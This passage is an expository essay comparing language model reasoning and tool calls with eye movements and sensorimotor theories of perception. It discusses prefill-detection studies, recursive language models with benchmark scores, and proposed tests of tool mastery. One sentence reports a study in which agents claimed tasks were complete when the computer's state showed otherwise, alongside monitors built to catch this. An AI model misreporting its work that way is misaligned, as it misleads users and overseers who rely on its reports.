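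*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also argues that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded. It distinguishes this recall from inferring an unknown fact from known ones. For example, a model that doesn't know where the band Oasis first played might infer the right answer after recalling that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there.

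When a model writes "Oasis formed in Manchester" from its weights, it is closer to remembering than to looking, because the information entered the model during training. The sentence still adds something the context lacked, so a defender of the comparison could call this sampling, with the context as the observer and the weights as the scene. But writing can't reveal a fact that is in neither the weights nor the context, such as whether the coin landed heads or tails.

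### Sums on paper and Tetris

People use writing in the same way. To multiply 347 by 86, most people write down 2,082 and 27,760, then add them to get 29,842. The page contains only what they put there, but they don't have to hold the first number in their heads while they work out the second.

A writer who looks back at the page still makes a real saccade, and may discover something new, such as that a 7 looks like a 1 or that the pen slipped. A language model has no equivalent, because the software copies each token into the context exactly. The only new information is which token the random draw selected.

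In 1994 the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio described a more active case in the video game Tetris, where players turn and shift falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Players turned the shapes more often than they needed to in order to place them. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about a second. Kirsh and Maglio called these extra turns epistemic actions, meaning actions that make a problem easier to solve instead of bringing the player physically closer to the goal.

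Only some of these moves are active sampling. A player who turns a shape while part of it is still hidden above the top of the screen may learn which shape it is. Turning a shape that is already in full view adds no information, because the player could have worked out how it would look. This second kind of move is closer to a model's written reasoning, but the game still performs the rotation for the player. A model has to compute every step it writes, so it is more like the person doing sums on paper.

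### Telling one's own words from inserted ones

Animals also have to distinguish what they cause from what happens around them. The scene seems to stay still when a saccade sweeps the image across the retina, but it seems to jump when a gentle press on the side of the eye moves the image. The usual explanation is that the brain compensates for movements it commanded. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, describe how areas that control movement send "efference copies" of their commands to other areas, which can then prepare for the expected input. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel with treating actions as interventions, and mention the hypothesis that this mechanism is why people can't tickle themselves.

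Rao and colleagues argue that transformers lack this mechanism because they have no separate controller to send the copies. Chat software does label which turns belong to the model, but a user or developer can insert text into one of those turns, which is called prefilling. Researchers have used prefilling to test whether a model can recognise its own words without relying on the label.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that a model's own words can supply the missing response to some extent. Five chat models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before it was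 trained as a chat assistant.

Part of the explanation is that a model represents how surprising each new token is, given its earlier prediction. When Asvin G. and Lindsey artificially raised this signal, the model became less certain of what came next. The brain also compares expected input with actual input when it uses efference copies. But low surprise doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because a predictable sentence by someone else is unsurprising too.

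Llama used a different process when asked directly whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. In one test, researchers gave it the prompt "Think of a food" and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model reported the insertion, but it stopped doing so when they replaced the prompt's stored keys and values with those from a prompt asking it to describe haggis. When the model had chosen a food freely, the same replacement could make it wrongly report an insertion, because its answer no longer matched the stored topic. The model was apparently comparing the answer with a topic it had settled on before writing. This resembles an efference copy in that an intention comes first. However, the model made the comparison only when it had to say whether text had been inserted, whereas the brain uses its copy during the movement.

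Other models can also detect inserted text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unrelated word into the replies of Claude models and asked the models whether they had meant to say it. They typically answered that it was an accident.

Such recognition is still unreliable. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that opposed a model's usual preferences, such as a preference between independent and blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never labeled its own text as inserted. With more explicit prompting, it detected up to 95% of inserted reasoning. Unless asked about authorship, models almost never mentioned that someone had replaced one of their turns.

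The models also relied on superficial clues. The Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more easily when it had been rewritten in another model's style. Some models were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 used formatting tags that the test software had left behind by mistake. Such clues let a model recognise its output afterwards, as people recognise their own handwriting, but that is different from sensing the act of writing.

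Recognising its own words would not protect a model from the coin mistake unless it also discounted them as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma instead gave extra weight to an answer only when it took the answer to be its own. Seeing its first answer made Gemma less likely to change its mind, but this effect disappeared when the researchers told it that the answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma's own answer added no evidence, whereas another model's answer might have been useful evidence.

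## When text answers: tools, search and sensorimotor contingencies

If a fact is in neither the context nor the weights, a model has to get it from outside, by searching the web, opening a file, running a program or asking the user. In each case the model writes a request, and something other than the model determines the reply. This would be like lifting the cup in the coin example.

### One call, step by step

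Suppose a billing program crashes with an error message showing that it divided by a variable named "rate", which was zero. A user gives the model the error message but not the program, which is a 1,024-line file. The model has one tool that searches the file for a string and another that opens it at a chosen line.

1. The model processes the error message and the descriptions of its tools. Its attention heads read "rate" and "zero" from the message, and it writes a call to search for "rate = 0", one token at a time.
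2. The harness, which is the software that runs the model and its tools, recognises a complete call and pauses the model. So far, the context has gained only tokens that the model wrote.
3. The harness runs the search, finds one match on line 212, and adds this result to the context.
4. The model computes keys and values for the new tokens. Its next queries can attend to "212", and it writes a call to open the file at line 200.
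5. The harness adds lines 200 to 263. They show that the program sets the rate to zero for customers without a contract, and the model explains this to the user.

New information arrives in steps 3 and 5, when the harness runs a call. Attention helps the model choose the call beforehand and read the result afterwards. If someone had disconnected the tools, the attention heads could have computed the same weights in step 1, but no line of the file would have arrived. A simple script without attention would have got the same result by sending the same search.

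The result $o$ depends on the call $a$ and on the state $E$ of whatever the tool consults:

$$o = g(a, E)$$

Unlike text that the model generates itself, $E$ can depend on a fact $S$ in the outside world. So for a model with context $D$ and weights $w$, the information gain

$$H(S \mid D, w) - H(S \mid D, w, a, o)$$

can be greater than zero.

How much information the model gains depends on the tool call. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of the program's 1,024 lines, the uncertainty is 10 bits. Opening 64 lines at random gains 0.71 bits on average, even if the model always recognises the fault when it sees it. Searching for "rate = 0" gains all 10 bits if the faulty line is the only one that contains that string. No eye movement can retrieve a line by its content like this, because a reader has to search the page to find a word.

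Not every tool call is an act of sampling. A calculator that multiplies 347 by 86 returns a number the model could have worked out, although using it may prevent a mistake. Reopening an unchanged file at the same line only adds a second copy of text already in the context. A broken search tool that returns the day's headlines for every query supplies new information, but the model's choice of query doesn't affect the result. A call that returns the current time does count, because the model could have done something else instead and its context and weights don't contain the answer.

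### A prompt outside the context

A model can sample a text or be given all of it, depending on where the software keeps the text. The clearest example is the recursive language model (RLM), described in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026; first released in December 2025). An ordinary model receives its whole prompt as context. An RLM is an ordinary model with a harness that stores the prompt outside the context, as a variable in a programming session.

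The model first receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length, its opening words and how to access the rest. It then writes code that prints a passage, searches for a word or cuts the text into pieces. The harness runs the code and adds the beginning of the printed output to the context. The code can also make a sub-call, which sends a piece of the prompt and a question to another copy of the model or to a smaller one, and stores the answer in a variable. The model keeps writing code until it stores its final answer in a variable.

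The main argument against the likeness relied on the premise that a model receives every token in its context before it computes the first query. This is still true of each forward pass in an RLM, but most of the prompt stays outside the context, and the model's code determines which passages enter it. No network processes text that the code never prints or sends to a sub-call, whereas sparse attention skips text that the network has already processed.

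In one run, GPT-5 wrote code that searched the prompt for general words such as "festival" and for the names of Filipino dishes and places, such as "pinakbet" and "La Union". For each term, the code printed up to five matches with 400 characters on either side. Some terms came from the question and others from what the model had learned in training. It used this knowledge to choose where to look in documents it hadn't read, much as viewers asked the ages of the people in Repin's painting almost ignored the furniture.

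Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four kinds of task. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers require several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG has questions that depend on nearly every line of a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs has questions that depend on nearly every pair of lines. One comparison system could run code and search the prompt by keyword. Another read everything in turn and summarised it whenever its context filled up. These are the scores out of 100 with GPT-5, a leading model at the time:

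| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole prompt in context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code and keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

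GPT-5's context holds 272,000 tokens, so the ordinary model scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit.

The RLM without sub-calls comes closest to isolating what looking contributes. It did well on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer. It did worse than a model with the whole list in its context on OOLONG, where nearly every line matters and searching for keywords is a poor substitute for reading.

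The full RLM did better on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs because it processed the text in small pieces and combined the answers with code. Both prompts fit into GPT-5's context, so the ordinary model had the same information. Only the tasks with prompts too long for the context can show a benefit from access to more text.

An RLM run on BrowseComp-Plus cost $0.99 on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the smaller GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read the documents. On the other tasks, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median ordinary GPT-5 run, but some RLM runs cost far more than any ordinary run. On short prompts, the RLM did slightly worse than the ordinary model. It was also slow because the harness ran sub-calls one at a time.

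Many of the failures concerned when to look and when to stop. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, made thousands of sub-calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Even with the warning, it made one sub-call per line in an OOLONG run, while GPT-5 used sub-calls sparingly. Qwen3-Coder scored higher on CodeQA without sub-calls (66.0) than with them (56.0). Models sometimes returned a plan as their final answer. The researchers saw no way of dividing the text more complicated than keyword search or cutting it into equal pieces. They did not measure how much each look contributed, as Yang and colleagues did for human fixations, so the scores don't show how well the models chose where to look.

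A follow-up study, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and also let sub-calls make their own sub-calls. The extra level led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers, long delays and much higher token use. Ahmad and Yu's model of eye movements avoids this kind of waste by weighing the cost of another look against its expected benefit. The original instructions for GPT-5, by contrast, encouraged it to use sub-calls as much as possible.

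An RLM also comes close to O'Regan's idea of the world as an outside memory. It keeps only the beginning of what its code prints, so it has to go back to the stored prompt for anything else. The harness in the billing example instead copies every result into the context, where it stays.

### How lawful text is

For the sensorimotor theory to apply, a system needs actions, input that varies lawfully with them, and a grasp of that variation that guides its behaviour. A tool-using model has actions, and its input depends on them. How lawful this dependence is varies from tool to tool:

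| Action | What usually holds | What can upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling through a file | Ten lines down and ten lines up restore the same view | Someone edits the file |
| Searching a file for an exact string | Every match contains the string, and lengthening the string never adds matches | Someone edits the file |
| Searching the web | The results have something to do with the words | Pages change, and so does the ranking |
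| Running a program | The same program with the same input gives the same output | Clocks, random numbers and software updates |
| Enlarging part of an image | Everything in the crop grows by the same factor | Very little, for a stored image |
| Asking a user again | The reply addresses the question | The user forgets, loses patience or has a change of mind |

Scrolling is the most like an eye movement. Let $n$ be the first visible line and $A_k$ the action of moving down by $k$ lines. As long as the view stays within the file,

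$$A_k(n) = n + k, \qquad A_j A_k = A_{j+k}, \qquad A_{-k} A_k = I$$

where $I$ leaves the view unchanged. Turning the eyes left and right follows the same pattern. If 50 lines are visible and the model moves down by 10, then 40 of them should reappear, shifted up by 10, and the last 10 should be new. The law predicts the shift, and any information gain comes from the new lines. A file of identical lines would look the same after every move, like the featureless line that the eye follows in Pak's example.

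Other actions have no good counterpart in vision. A small eye movement shifts the image a little, but changing one search term from "form" to "from" can replace every result. The laws of eye movement also hold in every scene a person looks at, and people make several saccades a second from infancy. With a tool, whoever wrote it sets the rules. One program may number the lines of a file from one and another from zero, and an update can change either.

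Text is also less likely to interrupt than a visual scene, where sudden movements attract the eyes. If a colleague edits the billing program after the model has opened it, the old lines stay in the context, and the model gets no sign of the change unless the harness reports it.

Asking a user is the least regular of these actions, and it may belong in a separate category. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, distinguishes coupling with the physical world from coupling with other agents, which has its own contingencies. People learn these too, as when a child finds out that asking for sweets a fifth time works differently from asking once.

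O'Regan and Noë distinguish the senses by their sensorimotor contingencies, so on their account even a model that had perfectly mastered scrolling and searching would not be seeing. At most, it would have a different sense with a very limited range.

### Testing for mastery

A model usually receives a written description of its tools, so it may be able to state the contingencies before calling any of them. That wouldn't satisfy O'Regan and Noë, who didn't think a stored description would give Ned Block's laptop practical mastery. *From cacophony to hierarchy* calls for evidence that a system anticipates how its actions will change its input, shows surprise when the contingencies fail, and makes perceptual distinctions based on practical knowledge of how things behave. Several experiments with text could provide some of this evidence.

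One way to test whether a model has grasped the contingency between its calls and the text they return is to measure its predictions. Researchers could show it lines 1 to 50 of a file and let it write a call that moves the view down by 10 lines. Before the harness runs the call, they would measure the probability the model assigns to each possible first line of the new view. It should favour line 11. They would then change only the number in the call, from 10 to 20, and measure again. A model that had grasped the contingency would now favour line 21, while one that only predicted that text would repeat would not change its prediction.

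Researchers could also alter the tool without telling the model, for example by reversing the direction of scrolling. Goggles that swap left and right similarly reverse the effect of an eye movement. If the model assigned a lower probability to the returned text, that would show only that it had not expected that text. It would be better evidence if the model tried a short move to check the direction and then corrected its later calls.

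In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) give a reason to prefer altered tools to simple prediction. Their example, from a 2024 article that Noë co-wrote, is a system that has learned the sequence of a traffic light. It can predict green, yellow and red, but it has no other way to respond when the light breaks. Someone who understands traffic lights can look for the fault or stop the traffic by hand.

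A third experiment would follow the design of the kitten carousel study. One copy of a model would choose the tool calls, and a second copy would receive a record of those calls and their results. Both would then use the same unfamiliar tool on new files. If the copy that chose the calls did better, this would support the learning claim.

Zhang and colleagues ran something close to the passive half of this experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded runs in which the much larger Qwen3-Coder worked as an RLM. Qwen3-8B's own score as an RLM rose from 26 to 32 on CodeQA, from 2 to 14 on BrowseComp-Plus and from 24 to 32 on OOLONG, although the recorded runs came from other tasks. So a model can get better at inspecting text by learning from another model's actions, which counts against a strict version of the learning claim for this skill. But the researchers didn't train a second copy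 on its own calls, and they expect such training will be needed to get the most out of RLMs.

They also had to clean the records first, because the large model had misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of the turns and the command for returning a variable in 13%. The model had instructions for using these commands, which were part of the interface through which it acted. Even a capable model with a written description of its tools can therefore lack practical mastery of them.

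*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on models that act, describes a 2024 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the predictions, and it was full of impossible streets and flyovers. A model could likewise predict a tool's usual results without a coherent grasp of what the tool does.

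Agents can also fail to use available feedback. In a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported completing tasks when the computer's state showed they had not. Engineers can add checks for this. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a search agent with separate monitors that compare the search results with the agent's reasoning and trigger a correction when the two stop agreeing. The designers built in this reaction, though, and the model did not learn it through practice. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models represent how surprising each new token is, and a learned reaction could build on that.

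There is little evidence on models that act. In their overview of internal models of the world, van Duijn and colleagues list only two studies of agents, from 2023 and 2024. In both, a planning program used a language model to simulate the results of an action, which is close to the prediction test but serves a different purpose. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that tests whether acting changes how a model represents what words mean.

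### Whether a tool-using model would qualify

Researchers disagree about whether passing such tests would be enough, largely because they rely on different versions of the sensorimotor claim. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets the strongest requirements. It describes a language model as an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can converse without being an agent. In their view, an agent has to produce and sustain itself, generate its own norms, and initiate its interactions with its environment. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does all of this. It builds its own membrane, some chemicals are good or bad for it as a result, and it regulates its movement accordingly. A language model depends on others to maintain it, and its goals come from training and from users.

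Barandiaran and Almendros also say that ChatGPT has no sensorimotor body, meaning that it can't sense its physical surroundings or move to change what it senses. They add that models which process images still lack the feedback loop in which an agent's actions create new sensory contingencies. This is true of a model that receives a single picture, but a model that crops the picture or scrolls through a file does change its own input. Barandiaran and Almendros partly allow for this, writing that tools define the "bodies" (their quotation marks) of such agents and that these additions make a model more of a source of its own interactions.

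Their remaining objection is that nothing is at stake for the model. If it never finds the fault in the billing program, only the customers suffer. The constitutive claim alone doesn't exclude tool-using models on this ground, because it requires only knowledge of contingencies. To exclude them, Barandiaran and Almendros would have to add that a perceiver must sustain itself and have goals that arise from doing so. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim without this addition would have to ask whether the model has mastered its tools.

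Rafiee and Sutton rely on the constitutive claim more directly. They defend an enactive view in which perception is the mastery of contingencies that can't exist without a body. The arrangement of an animal's joints, muscles and sense organs determines which movements it can make and what it can find out. On this view, a list of rules linking tool calls to results would not be enough for perception.

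However, their closing questions include whether embodiment in AI requires a robot or could mean "a software agent with tools and APIs" (interfaces through which one program uses another). There is a case for the broader answer, since a search tool that returns at most five passages limits what a model can find, rather as a short arm limits what a person can reach. Their other objections would still stand. They hold that language models can't judge their own success without outside signals, and that reinforcement learning, a field Sutton helped found, is closer to the enactive view because the system learns from its own actions. But they consider reinforcement learning incomplete too, because designers usually decide what counts as success.

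The framework in *From cacophony to hierarchy* requires a continuous two-way link between a system's actions and its input, and it concludes that language models have no sensorimotor coupling at all. A model with tools has a two-way link, but it works in turns, because the model writes a call, waits, and then reads the reply. Saccades are also separate events, but light keeps reaching the eye between them, and the eyes can follow a moving object without a pause. Excluding a tool-using model on these grounds requires both the constitutive claim and a demand for continuous contact. That demand would also exclude a person who explored a room through photographs taken on request.

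A more permissive approach treats each requirement as evidence. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) explains how to derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and use them to judge how likely it is that a particular system is conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed one such indicator, which a system meets if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses this model in perception or control. In van Duijn and colleagues' summary, the essential part is that the model helps the system distinguish changes it caused from changes in the world, not that the system has a physical body.

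For example, a model that scrolls down 10 lines in a file could expect 40 lines to reappear, notice that only 39 did, and conclude that someone had edited the file. If it regularly used such predictions, there would be a good case that it meets the indicator in a small way. Producing the right tool call is weaker evidence, because a model could have learned which calls usually follow which requests without predicting their results.

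A person can use this indicator without accepting the constitutive claim, but they must think that a version of it about conscious experience might be true. The helping and learning claims give no reason to expect consciousness in a system that predicts the results of its actions.

Van Duijn and colleagues give tools more weight when discussing the meaning of words. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". They write that this provides the link between perception and action asked for by sceptics, who have argued that a system trained only on text can't connect words with the world. They add that the feedback arrives mostly as text, involves no physical danger, and changes the weights only if developers use the records for further training. In their overview of the indicators of consciousness, they still credit only robots with embodiment.

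For their argument about words, the learning claim is enough, and so is the weaker claim that acting is one way to learn what a word refers to. Nisioti and colleagues also emphasise learning. They note that access to the web and other software greatly extends a language model's environment and gives it new possibilities for action. They would call an agent "enacted" if its abilities kept developing through training on its own interactions, and they count in-context learning as a weak form of this. If an agent with fixed weights works out that its scrolling tool runs backwards, it will have to discover this again once the record of its calls is gone, unless it saves a note somewhere it will look.
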